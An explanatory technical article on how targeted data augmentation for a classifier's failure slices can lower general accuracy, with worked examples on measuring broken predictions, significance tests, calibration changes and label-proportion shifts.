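# Accuracy cost of targeted data augmentation: when fixing specific failures of a classifier hurts its general performance

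## What targeted augmentation is and how it can cost accuracy

Targeted augmentation is a way to repair a classifier that fails on one recognizable kind of input. Developers collect or generate many more examples of that kind, label them, add them to the training data and retrain the model. Accuracy on those inputs usually rises, but sometimes the retrained model does worse on inputs that the old one handled well, or makes the same predictions on them with less confidence. *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) calls this loss of accuracy "interference".

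In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) studied safety classifiers, which pass or block a chatbot's exchanges with its users. They list fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) among the ways to correct such a classifier, but warn that it "carries regression risk", meaning it may break something that used to work. Their own maintenance system first refits a small correction layer on top of the classifier, and fine-tunes the classifier itself only when that isn't enough. Refitting the layer was enough in 79 of 100 simulated episodes of shifting traffic under a tight labeling budget.

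### A sentiment model that misreads negation

A sentiment model, for example, is a classifier that takes the text of a review and gives a probability to each of the labels positive, neutral and negative. It predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training uses labeled reviews to adjust the model's parameters to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The loss for one review is usually −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This loss is about 0.06 when that probability is 0.94 and about 2.8 when it is 0.06, so confident mistakes add much more to the training loss than confident correct predictions do.

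Developers keep some labeled reviews out of training to test the model. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on such held-out data, drawn the same way as the original training data and left unaltered.

A model can do well by that measure and still make systematic errors. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) asked users to probe a commercial sentiment model, and one user tried several negated sentences. The model correctly assigned "This is not good" a zero probability of being positive, but it assigned 0.28 to a similar complaint about a pizza and 0.94 to "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

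Reviews with this roundabout kind of negation form a failure slice, a describable group of inputs on which the model's accuracy is well below its average. Good models can have such slices too. He et al. cite a sentiment model that was 95% accurate overall but 90% accurate on reviews of clubs and 85% on reviews of movie theaters.

In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for groups that make up less than 5% of the data and on which accuracy is more than one percentage point below overall accuracy. They show why rarity alone isn't enough, using a model that judges whether the person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. Yellow-haired people were rare and the model did badly on them. Adding generated pictures of them raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points. Red-haired people were also rare, but the model wasn't failing on them, and adding pictures of them lowered accuracy on that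 group by 0.81 points.

Targeted augmentation differs from the general augmentation that most image training pipelines already include. General augmentation applies random crops and flips to all images, without targeting a particular failure. It assumes that a cropped or flipped image keeps its label. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that aggressive distortions can violate this assumption and leave the model overconfident or badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence no longer matches the share of its predictions that are correct. General augmentation can also reduce accuracy on some classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), stronger random cropping cut average accuracy by 0.6% on 104 underrepresented classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

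Adversarial training is closer to targeted augmentation, since it also trains on failures. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes it as adding perturbed copies of training examples that keep their label but that the current model misclassifies. The perturbations are typically too small for a person to notice. An algorithm creates these failures by perturbing each training example, whereas a failure slice is a group of natural inputs with something in common. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) uses "targeted" for a different technique, which randomizes misleading features of a data source, such as the color of the stain on a tissue slide, while preserving the useful ones.

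### The repair loop

Repairing a model normally means repeating a loop in which someone finds a slice, gathers samples for it, retrains the model and tests it again. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's system, a large language model generates sentences similar to known failures, and a person reviews the most promising ones and keeps those that are valid. Starting from five examples, they repeated the loop until new failures became hard to find. For sentiment topics, this took just under four rounds on average and produced about 56 sentences per topic, which is very little data for model training.

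Testing a model again after a fix matters as much as the first test. One sentiment model wrongly labeled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After a round of fixing, it often labeled strongly worded sentences about immigration as neutral too, including "I oppose the muslim ban". The next round of testing found this error, and adding more samples corrected it.

Companies now automate much of this. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads text in images, describes an agent that sorts the model's errors into recurring patterns and generates controlled variants of the difficult cases. The developers mix these variants with the base training data at a fixed ratio, then score the new model on a frozen set of hard examples. They keep those examples, and anything derived from them, out of all training data, because otherwise the model could pass by having seen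 the answers. They also run a separate regression check for damage outside the targeted patterns.

"Retrain" can mean training from scratch or fine-tuning. Training from scratch discards the old model's parameters and trains a new model on the old data and the new samples together. Xu and colleagues did this with 80,000 photographs and 1,000 generated ones, and the clean accuracy of one model rose from 90.68% to 91.69%. Fine-tuning starts from the old model's parameters and continues training, either on the new samples alone or on a mixture of old and new data. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned on equal parts of new samples and original training data. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a large image classifier on 600 pictures from 30 groups on which it tended to fail.

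Training from scratch is common in industry when the old data are still available, but it takes a lot of computation. Starting from the old model's parameters can be even slower and give lower accuracy, even when all the old data are kept. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, found this with an image classifier that had been trained on 70 classes and had to learn 30 more. Shrinking the old parameters and adding a little randomness before training resumed was enough to overtake scratch training. When they also changed the loss, the choice of examples and the learning schedule, continued training matched the accuracy of scratch training with 2.7 times less computation.

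### What a gain on the slice is worth overall

Whether a repair pays off in overall accuracy is a matter of simple accounting. Let *p* be the slice's share of ordinary inputs. Then:

overall change = *p* × (change on the slice) + (1 − *p*) × (change elsewhere)

Suppose that indirect negation occurs in 2% of reviews and the repair raises accuracy on those reviews from 70% to 90%. That 20-point gain adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points to overall accuracy. A loss of 0.4 / 0.98, or about 0.41 points, on all the other reviews cancels it. In a batch of 100,000 reviews, the classifier gets 400 more of the 2,000 negated ones right, but 400 new mistakes among the other 98,000 would cancel that gain and be hard to notice by reading the output.

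Real slices are often about this small. The ten slices that He and colleagues repaired in a language-inference task averaged 88 examples in a test set of 4,908, or 1.8%. Accuracy on them rose by an average of 4.28 points, but a gain of that size on one slice of average size raises overall accuracy by less than 0.08 points. He and colleagues define interference as the drop in accuracy on the whole validation set, which includes the slice. When accuracy on the slice improves, their figure therefore slightly understates the drop outside it.

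The value of *p* depends on where the model will be used. If the sentiment model moves to a site where a fifth of reviews contain indirect negation, the same 20-point gain adds 4 points to overall accuracy, and accuracy on the other reviews would have to fall by 5 points to cancel it. The identity weights every mistake equally, which a developer may not want, and it leaves out changes in confidence that don't alter a prediction.

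The measured loss of accuracy varies. When Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired six topics in a model that detects duplicate questions, its validation accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.1%. They call the effect negligible, but it was statistically significant, and offsetting it would take a 40-point gain on a slice containing 2% of the data. The same repair raised accuracy from 44.4% to 53.8% on a separate, much harder set of question pairs, so the model had certainly learned something useful. Their sentiment model's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

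Gao and colleagues found no loss of overall accuracy. Accuracy on the groups of images the model had been failing on rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. They also checked where accuracy seemed most likely to drop. For instance, the old model tended to label lemons next to tea as consommé, so they tested whether the new one could still recognize consommé. Accuracy across 19 such control groups went from 91.3% to 91.9%. Xu and colleagues say this kind of simple fine-tuning can lower accuracy on images the model used to handle well. That may be true in general, but Gao and colleagues' measurements don't show it.

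The clearest example of a repair that didn't reduce accuracy elsewhere comes from a toy problem small enough to test on every possible input. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained small models to count how often each symbol occurs in a short sequence. One model with a perfect score on its sampled test failed on sequences in which a symbol appeared seven times. A second model of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, all with a symbol that appeared six or seven times. After the researchers added training examples with these larger counts, all five retrained models got every possible input right.

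### Why a cost is surprising

There is a good argument that correct extra data should never hurt. Adding correctly labeled negated reviews changes how often each kind of review occurs in training, but it does not change P(*y*|*x*), the true probability of each label *y* given a review *x*. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

Now write *q*(*x*) for the frequency of review *x* in training and *f*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the model assigns. With unlimited data, the average training loss is:

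Σₓ *q*(*x*) × [ Σᵧ P(*y*|*x*) × (−log *f*(*y*|*x*)) ]

For each review, the part in square brackets is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The frequency *q*(*x*) only multiplies this part. A model flexible enough to fit each review separately can therefore minimize all the bracketed parts at once, and it gives the same answers with the same confidence whatever the mix of reviews, provided that every kind of review still occurs in it.

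Ge, Tang and colleagues extend the argument to finite data in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023). (Maximum likelihood estimation means minimizing the loss above.) They assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true relation exactly. With enough training examples, the excess loss on the target inputs is then at most proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/*n*, up to a logarithmic factor. Here *n* is the number of training examples, and I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely the parameters can be estimated from the training inputs and the target inputs, respectively. For a repair, the training inputs are the enlarged set and the target inputs are ordinary reviews. A lopsided training set makes the trace larger, so the model needs more data, but the excess loss still shrinks toward zero as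 *n* grows.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that some setting of the parameters matches the truth. If none does, the model can't fit every input well, and training favors the inputs that are common in the training data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) warns that the resulting model can differ drastically from the best one for the inputs that matter. Ge and colleagues argue, in effect, that modern networks are so large that the assumption nearly holds.

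Even when every added label is correct, augmentation can increase a model's error if there is too little data to determine its weights. Raghunathan and colleagues give an example with no noise and no wrong labels. In a simple case of it, a linear model has two unknown weights whose true values are 1 and 0. The original data determine neither weight, and training picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets both to 0. Adding one correct sample, in which both features equal 1 and the output is therefore 1, changes both weights to ½. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If ordinary inputs vary along the two features independently, with variances λ₁ and λ₂ around zero, the expected squared error changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. The added sample therefore increases the error on ordinary inputs whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁.

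A matching pattern appeared in real networks. Adversarial training raised the error on unperturbed images, but this increase shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that it would disappear with unlimited data.

When a repair does lower clean accuracy, some condition of the argument has failed. The data may be too few or the model too small, as in the cases above. The added samples may have shifted the proportions of labels and phrases that the model relies on when the text doesn't clearly indicate a label. Some labels may be wrong or ambiguous. He and colleagues found heavy interference in the same duplicate-question dataset on which Ribeiro and Lundberg lost 0.8 points, and attributed it to inconsistent labeling. For example, "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" were marked as duplicates while similar pairs were not. Fine-tuning may also have caused forgetting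 by overwriting parameters that the model's older predictions relied on. Gao and colleagues suspect that models smaller than theirs are more prone to this. Retraining from scratch rules out forgetting but doesn't remove the other causes.

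## Measuring what a repair fixes and what it breaks

To judge a repair, developers run the old and new models on the same held-out inputs and compare the answers one by one. They need examples from the failure slice that were not used in the repair, to see whether the improvement carries over to new cases. They also need ordinary data in its usual proportions, to see whether performance on other inputs changed. They must keep both sets out of training and out of decisions such as how many samples to add and when to stop. They use a separate validation set for those decisions, because making them with the test set makes the repair look better than it is.

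### Broken and fixed predictions

On most inputs the two models will both be right or both be wrong. The rest are broken predictions, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and fixed predictions, where the reverse happened. Research on model updates calls these negative and positive flips. For *N* test inputs:

change in accuracy = (fixed − broken) / *N*

Two updates that change accuracy by the same amount can break very different numbers of predictions. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two updates lower accuracy equally, but one breaks 1 prediction in 10 and the other breaks 3 in 10. In the paper's experiments, detectors missed up to 3–6% of previously detected malware after an update. Attackers can reuse old malware, so catching a new sample doesn't make up for missing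 an old one. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about facts: knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

Published rates of broken predictions aren't always comparable. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, divide the number of broken predictions by all test inputs. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the inputs that the old model got right. If the old model was 50% accurate, the second method gives twice the rate of the first.

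Percentages can also mislead when the slice is small. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repairs image classifiers by editing a few hundred of their weights, without adding any data. On average, the repairs corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors and broke 1.5% of the predictions that had been right. In one case, where the classifier kept mistaking one class of image for another, the repair corrected 95.2% of these errors and broke 0.9% of the correct predictions. But the test set contained 21 of the targeted errors and about 9,118 correct predictions, so the repair corrected 20 predictions and broke about 82. It may also have fixed some errors that it didn't target, which the repair rate doesn't count.

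Some customers want a repair to break no predictions at all, as they might with ordinary software. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to meet that demand at Fujitsu with a classifier of car images, again by editing weights. They tested 66 settings, ten times each. They could keep overall accuracy from falling, but when they tried to prevent every broken prediction in both the training and test data, very few repairs remained, sometimes one or none.

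A limit on broken predictions is more practical. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) sets such a limit for a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions about images. The threshold for declining depends on how many originally correct answers the model would lose on held-out images.

### Testing whether accuracy really changed

Suppose that developers test a sentiment model on 10,000 ordinary reviews before and after a repair, with these results:

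| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 8,860 | 340 |
| **Old model wrong** | 300 | 500 |

Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.6%, a small drop but about enough to cancel a 20-point gain on a slice containing 2% of reviews. The overall change also doesn't show that 340 predictions went from correct to wrong.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 640 reviews that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the two models were equally accurate in general, each of these reviews would be as likely to be fixed as broken, like the toss of a fair coin. With *b* broken and *c* fixed predictions, the chance of seeing at least *b* broken ones is:

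*p* = Σₖ C(*b* + *c*, *k*) / 2^(*b* + *c*), summing over *k* from *b* to *b* + *c*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Here *p* is about 0.06, the chance of at least 340 heads in 640 tosses. By the usual 5% standard, this isn't enough evidence that accuracy fell. But the repair still broke 340 predictions, and the test only compares the numbers of broken and fixed predictions. Developers should report both counts along with the *p*-value.

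The same loss of 0.4 points can give very different results:

| Reviews tested | Broken | Fixed | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 0 | below 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 100 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 340 | 300 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 28 | 20 | 0.16 |

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this one-sided version of the test for detecting a decline. They also give an approximate formula for its power, the chance that it detects a true accuracy loss of δ at the 5% level:

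power ≈ 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(*N*/*d*))

Here *d* is the share of inputs that exactly one model gets right, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Detecting a loss of 0.4 points with 80% probability takes about 9,300 reviews if *d* is 2.4%, as in the second row of the table, but about 24,700 if *d* is 6.4%, as in the third. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, a drop of 0.3 points was statistically significant on about 20,000 questions.

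The total number of flips can't replace this test. Two compressed versions of one language model each differed from the original in correctness on about 9% of questions. One lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a clearly significant drop, and the other lost none.

The same test can show whether the repair worked on the failure slice, with the counts of fixed and broken predictions swapped in the formula. A few examples can be enough if nearly all the changes are improvements. In an illustration from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 cases and breaks 1, which gives a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.02.

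Developers can avoid a lot of labeling by running both models on a large collection of unlabeled reviews and asking people to label only those on which the predictions differ. Where the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the repair neither fixed nor broke those predictions.

### How many predictions break anyway

Retraining breaks some predictions even without added samples. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of some parameters. On a duplicate-question task, the second model broke 2.32% of all predictions, although accuracy fell by only 0.20 points. On a language-inference task, it broke 3.56%, and accuracy fell by 0.27 points. Moving to a larger version of BERT raised accuracy on duplicate questions by 0.35 points but broke 2.82% of predictions, eight times the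 net gain. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found similar instability in tasks whose outputs are more complex than a single label, where a new seed alone broke at least 1.55% of predictions.

A large language model's answers can change even without retraining. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, in some cases with different software or hardware, rounding error in the calculations caused 1.3–2.8% of its answers to change from right to wrong or the reverse.

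A fair comparison therefore needs a second retrained model. It should start from the same point as the repaired model and train for the same amount, but with ordinary samples in place of the targeted ones. If the repaired model breaks 3.4% of predictions and this comparison model breaks 3.0%, the targeted samples probably account for only a small part of the breakage. Repeating both runs with several seeds shows how much the difference varies.

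Guessing adds more noise on a failure slice, where accuracy may be barely above chance. Harmon and colleagues estimate this effect by assuming that each prediction is either reliably correct or a random guess. With two possible labels, the expected share of predictions that break by luck is (1 − old accuracy) × (1 − new accuracy). On a slice where accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, that is 0.40 × 0.35, or 14%, and the same share would be fixed by luck. But the assumption is doubtful for systematic failures, since a model that mishandles negation makes those errors with high confidence, not by guessing.

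### Control slices

A repair can leave overall accuracy unchanged and still make predictions much worse on a small group of inputs. Inputs that resemble the added samples but have a different label are most at risk. If all the added reviews with indirect negation are negative, the retrained model may learn to associate "I didn't think" with bad reviews. It could then label "I didn't think eggs could be this good" as negative.

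A control slice tests for this. Developers identify what the added samples have in common, then collect or write inputs that share it but have a different label. For the negation repair, these would be positive reviews with the same phrasing. Reviews that praise eggs in plain words are a useful second control because they show whether the model has started to associate the topic with complaints. Gao and colleagues ran a control of this kind when they checked their model on consommé after teaching it to recognize lemons beside tea.

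Xie and colleagues' tests of separate language skills show how much an ordinary test set can miss. They tested models that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, using 500 template-generated sentence pairs for each skill. The old model made no errors on pairs that differed only by a synonym, but its larger replacement got 42% of them wrong. On one test that swapped active and passive voice, the replacement broke 90% of predictions. On ordinary test data for the same kind of task, it broke less than 6%.

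These results varied greatly with the random seed, because a model tended to pass or fail almost all of a test's inputs together. This violates the assumption in McNemar's test that each input is independent evidence. Five hundred sentences from one template may provide little more evidence than a single example, so control slices need varied wording, and developers should try more than one seed.

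### Changes in confidence

Counting broken predictions misses changes in the model's probabilities that leave its predictions the same. Log loss, the same average loss used in training but computed on held-out data, captures these changes. If the probability of a review's correct label falls from 0.94 to 0.70, the prediction stays correct, but the log loss for that review rises from 0.06 to 0.36.

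Calibration error measures something narrower, namely how far confidence is from accuracy. The usual method groups predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0, and computes:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |accuracyᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|

where *n*ᵢ is the number of predictions in bin *i*. Both measures can get worse while accuracy holds. Imagine a model with two labels that is right on 92% of reviews and always has a confidence of 0.92. A repair might change its confidence without changing any prediction:

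| Confidence | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 92% | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 92% | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The log loss is almost the same for the overconfident model and the underconfident one, but the practical effects differ. Suppose a company has staff read every review that the model classifies with confidence below 0.8. After the change to 0.75, staff would have to read all the reviews. After the change to 0.99, they would still read none, but anyone relying on the stated confidence would expect 1% of the predictions to be wrong when 8% were.

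Calibration error can also miss problems. The original model in this example has a calibration error of zero, even though its constant confidence is useless for finding its mistakes. This is one reason to report log loss as well. Developers should compute both metrics separately for the failure slice, the control slices and ordinary data, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. On a slice with a few dozen examples, calibration error computed with ten bins would mostly reflect noise, so comparing average confidence with accuracy is more reliable.

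McNemar's test doesn't apply to log loss because it needs outcomes that are either right or wrong, but Kübler and colleagues extend their approach to such scores with a permutation test. This kind of test repeatedly swaps the old and new scores on randomly chosen inputs. The *p*-value is the share of these shuffles that produce an average difference at least as large as the real one.

Low confidence before an update may also warn that a prediction will break. Sheng and Lu studied six language model updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points. On a multiple-choice exam, they compared predictions that broke with ones that stayed correct. For five of the updates, the old model had been less confident about the broken prediction in 74–84% of pairs, where 50% would be chance. The pattern reversed for the sixth update, which replaced a far weaker model. On programming problems, the pattern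 was weaker and less consistent, at 44–70%.

Choosing among labels is more like taking a multiple-choice exam than like programming, so a classifier's low-confidence predictions are a sensible place to look for breakage, but they shouldn't be the only place. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases an update also breaks high-confidence predictions, for example because of misleading patterns in the data.

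### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Developers can run a small trial before attempting a full repair. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed such a trial to find out why a model fails on a "challenge dataset", a collection of examples designed to expose a weakness. They fine-tuned the model on up to 1,000 challenge examples and stopped once accuracy on the original validation data had not improved for five passes through the training examples. They then tested it on held-out data from both the original and challenge datasets.

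If the model improves on the challenge examples and keeps its accuracy on the original data, the original training data probably lacked variety. This happened in language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the irrelevant words "and false is not true" to the second sentence lowered the models' accuracy. Training one of them on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap between its original and challenge accuracy, with little harm elsewhere.

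If neither accuracy changes much, more samples of the same kind are unlikely to help. Liu and colleagues saw this with misspelled words, even when one model had a component that reads individual letters. They concluded that the weakness lay in the model.

Sometimes a repair lowers accuracy on the original test. Training on just 100 examples closed one natural language inference model's whole gap on a test of numerical reasoning, but made the model substantially worse on ordinary sentence pairs. It had probably learned a shortcut instead of arithmetic. In 2,664 of the 7,596 challenge examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those examples were labeled "neutral". Three simple rules based on these phrases correctly labeled 82% of the whole dataset. A control slice of examples that contained "more than" but had a label other than "neutral" would have exposed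 the shortcut.

The same thing happened in reading comprehension, where the challenge was to ignore a misleading sentence at the end of each passage. After training on 400 examples, one model closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on the original test fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that it relied on the fixed position of the misleading sentence.

Such a fall is a reason to look for shortcuts in the samples before collecting more of them. It doesn't prove that shortcuts caused it, since fine-tuning used only challenge examples and some of the loss could be forgetting. Liu and colleagues also reported results for the learning rate that worked best on the challenge, which may have made the damage look larger than necessary. If nearly all the challenge examples have one label, the model can learn to predict that label, so the trial gives little information about the weakness itself.

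Later work found the same cost in other tasks. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to inference from tables, with 100 to 300 altered examples. Accuracy rose on difficult altered examples but fell on the original test sets. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) extended the method to question answering, using challenge sets both to test for a model's reliance on misleading cues and to reduce it.

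### The trial run in Targeted Data Generation

He and colleagues use a similar trial to decide which slices to repair. They group the validation data into clusters and look for those with unusually many errors. They split each cluster into a training half and a test half, then train a new model on the original training data mixed with the training half of one cluster. This gives that cluster extra influence and imitates the effect of adding new samples.

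Write M for the old model and M′ for the new one. "Generalization in context" is the gain on unseen examples from the same cluster:

GC = accuracy of M′ on the cluster's held-out examples − accuracy of M on them

"Interference in context" is the loss on the whole validation set:

IC = accuracy of M on the validation set − accuracy of M′ on it

A good candidate for repair has high GC and an IC near or below zero. If GC is near zero, adding examples from the cluster doesn't help the classifier with the rest of the cluster. The cluster may be too hard, or its members may have nothing useful in common.

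The results depend heavily on how the clusters are made. He and colleagues compared clusters based on general-purpose text representations with clusters based on the target model's own internal representation. A third method also used the model's representation but required every example in a cluster to have the same label. They tried these on SST, a set of movie reviews labeled by sentiment, and MNLI, a language-inference dataset. The averages, with 0.01 equal to one percentage point, were:

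| Clustering method | SST: GC | SST: IC | MNLI: GC | MNLI: IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | −0.0010 | 0.0000 | −0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| General-purpose representation | 0.0064 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 |
| Model's own representation | 0.0110 | −0.0002 | 0.0280 | −0.0017 |
| Model's own representation, one label per cluster | 0.1319 | 0.1930 | 0.0434 | 0.0023 |

On SST, repairing single-label clusters raised accuracy by 13 points within the cluster and lowered it by 19 points overall. He et al. attribute both changes to label imbalance. A model that learns to predict "negative" more often will do better on an entirely negative cluster and worse on positive reviews, without becoming any better at telling the two apart.

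Their selection rule takes the clusters with the highest error rates under each method and chooses the method with the largest average GC minus average IC. On SST, this rule favors the model's own representation. On MNLI, the averages in the table would favor single-label clusters (0.041 against 0.030), but He and colleagues used the model's own representation for both datasets. That was probably wise, since some of the extra GC for single-label clusters may come from the same label effect.

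The rule also gives a point gained on one small cluster the same weight as a point lost on the whole dataset. Only IC matters for overall accuracy, because the validation set already includes the cluster. GC is still useful for checking that the model learned something.

On QQP, the duplicate-question dataset with inconsistent labels, every clustering method produced high interference, and trial repairs brought no real benefit. He et al. suggest cleaning the data instead, but didn't test whether correcting the labels would reduce the interference.

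For the actual repairs, 12 people each spent 90 minutes on one cluster. Two of the clusters came from SST and ten from MNLI. Each person labeled sentences generated by the language model GPT-3 and kept those where their label differed from the classifier's. He and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier on all the new samples mixed with original training data, using two original samples for every new one on MNLI. Average accuracy on the selected clusters rose from 81.45% to 83.00% on SST, and from 60.57% to 64.85% on MNLI. Seven of the ten MNLI clusters improved and the other three stayed the same. Some had improved more when repaired alone. One reached 75.68% by itself but only 68.18% in the joint repair, so repairs can interfere with one another too.

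After the repair, accuracy on held-out ordinary data rose from 93.77% to 94.32% on SST and from 93.46% to 93.62% on MNLI. The SST test set had about 436 reviews, so the gain there is two or three reviews. Even if the repair fixed three reviews and broke none, the *p*-value would be 0.125. The MNLI gain is about 8 sentence pairs out of 4,908. These results are good evidence that the repair did no great harm, but only weak evidence that it improved overall accuracy.

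When He and colleagues added the same amount of data by a cruder method, automatically paraphrasing examples from the clusters, MNLI accuracy fell from 93.46% to 86.45%, a net loss of about 344 correct predictions. Average accuracy fell even on the clusters the paraphrases were meant to improve, from 60.57% to 53.32%. On SST, overall accuracy fell less, from 93.77% to 92.26%.

The cluster results also need caution because the clusters are small. The MNLI clusters averaged 88 examples, and some were much smaller. Accuracy on one rose from 53.85% to 61.54% when it was repaired alone, which matches a change from 7 to 8 correct answers out of 13. Even in a cluster of 88, a gain of 4.28 points is fewer than four examples, and four fixed predictions with none broken would not quite reach the 5% standard. Kübler and colleagues handle several small test sets by adding up their broken and fixed predictions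 and testing the totals. This can hide serious damage to a single set, so they also test the largest standardized drop separately.

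## How added failures change the proportions a classifier learns

In many repairs, developers choose the added reviews partly by label. The argument that correct extra data should never hurt doesn't cover these repairs, because it assumes that developers choose reviews by their text alone. For example, a model that treats "I didn't think" as the start of a complaint makes its mistakes on praise, so developers who collect only its mistakes will add mostly positive reviews. Positive reviews then make up a larger share of the training data than of the reviews the model classifies in use, and the retrained model may lean toward "positive" even on reviews without any negation.

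### The shift in log-odds

Take a sentiment model with two labels, positive (+) and negative (−). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a review *x* is positive are:

P(+|*x*) / P(−|*x*) = [P(+) / P(−)] × [P(*x*|+) / P(*x*|−)]

The first factor on the right is the label odds, the ratio of positive to negative reviews overall. The second is how much more often the text *x* occurs among positive reviews than among negative ones. Suppose that a repair multiplies the label odds by *r* but leaves the mix of texts within each label unchanged. The odds for every review are then *r* times what they were, so:

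new log-odds = old log-odds + log *r*

For example, developers with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews might add 2,500 positive ones. The split goes from 50/50 to 60/40, so *r* is 1.5 and log *r* is about 0.41. If a review had a 0.45 probability of being positive, its odds rise from 0.82 to 1.23. Its probability is now 0.55, so the prediction changes from negative to positive. A correct negative prediction with 80% confidence stays negative, but its confidence falls to about 73%, while one with 99% confidence falls only to 98.5%.

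The shift flips a review's prediction from negative to positive if its old probability of being positive was between 1/(1 + *r*) and 0.5, or between 0.4 and 0.5 here. Suppose 5% of reviews are in this range, with an average probability of 0.45. If the old model was well calibrated, 45% of them really are positive, so the shift corrects 2.25% of all predictions but makes another 2.75% wrong, which lowers accuracy by 0.5 points.

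Only the label odds in the data used for retraining matter. Adding 56 sentences to 10,000 reviews hardly changes them. But Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned on equal parts of new and original data. If all the new samples in such a mix are positive, the split becomes 75/25 and *r* is 3. By the formula, every review with an old positive probability above 0.25 would then be classified as positive. This probably caused the problem with He and colleagues' single-label clusters.

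If the formula holds, developers can correct the new model by subtracting log *r* from its log-odds. They can instead raise the threshold for predicting "positive" from 0.5 to *r*/(1 + *r*), or 0.6 here, which corrects the predictions but not the probabilities. With more than two labels, they divide each label's probability by the factor by which its share of the training data changed, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. In each case, the new training proportions should be compared with those in the data the model will be used on. If 60% of those reviews are positive, the 60/40 model needs no correction.

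Skipping the correction usually lowers overall accuracy. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), which studied decision trees, found that the classifier gets better on the label with extra samples but that its overall accuracy "will almost always suffer". The drop may be small when the labels are easy to tell apart, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out, because few predictions are then close to the threshold.

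### Evidence from risk prediction

Medical risk models offer a direct test of the formula. Most diseases are rare, so researchers often balance the training data before fitting a model. They may copy the rare cases (random oversampling), interpolate between them to create artificial ones (SMOTE), or discard common cases (undersampling).

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tried all three on simulated patients. They used logistic regression, which computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of features plus a constant called the intercept. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), sampling by label changes only the intercept of such a model, provided that the model has the right form. The simulated models overestimated risk by about as much as the formula predicts:

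| Patients with the condition | log *r* after balancing | Median overestimate in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | at least 4.5 |
| 10% | 2.20 | at least 2.1 |
| 30% | 0.85 | at least 0.7 |

An error of 4.6 means that a patient with a true risk of 1% gets a predicted risk of 50%.

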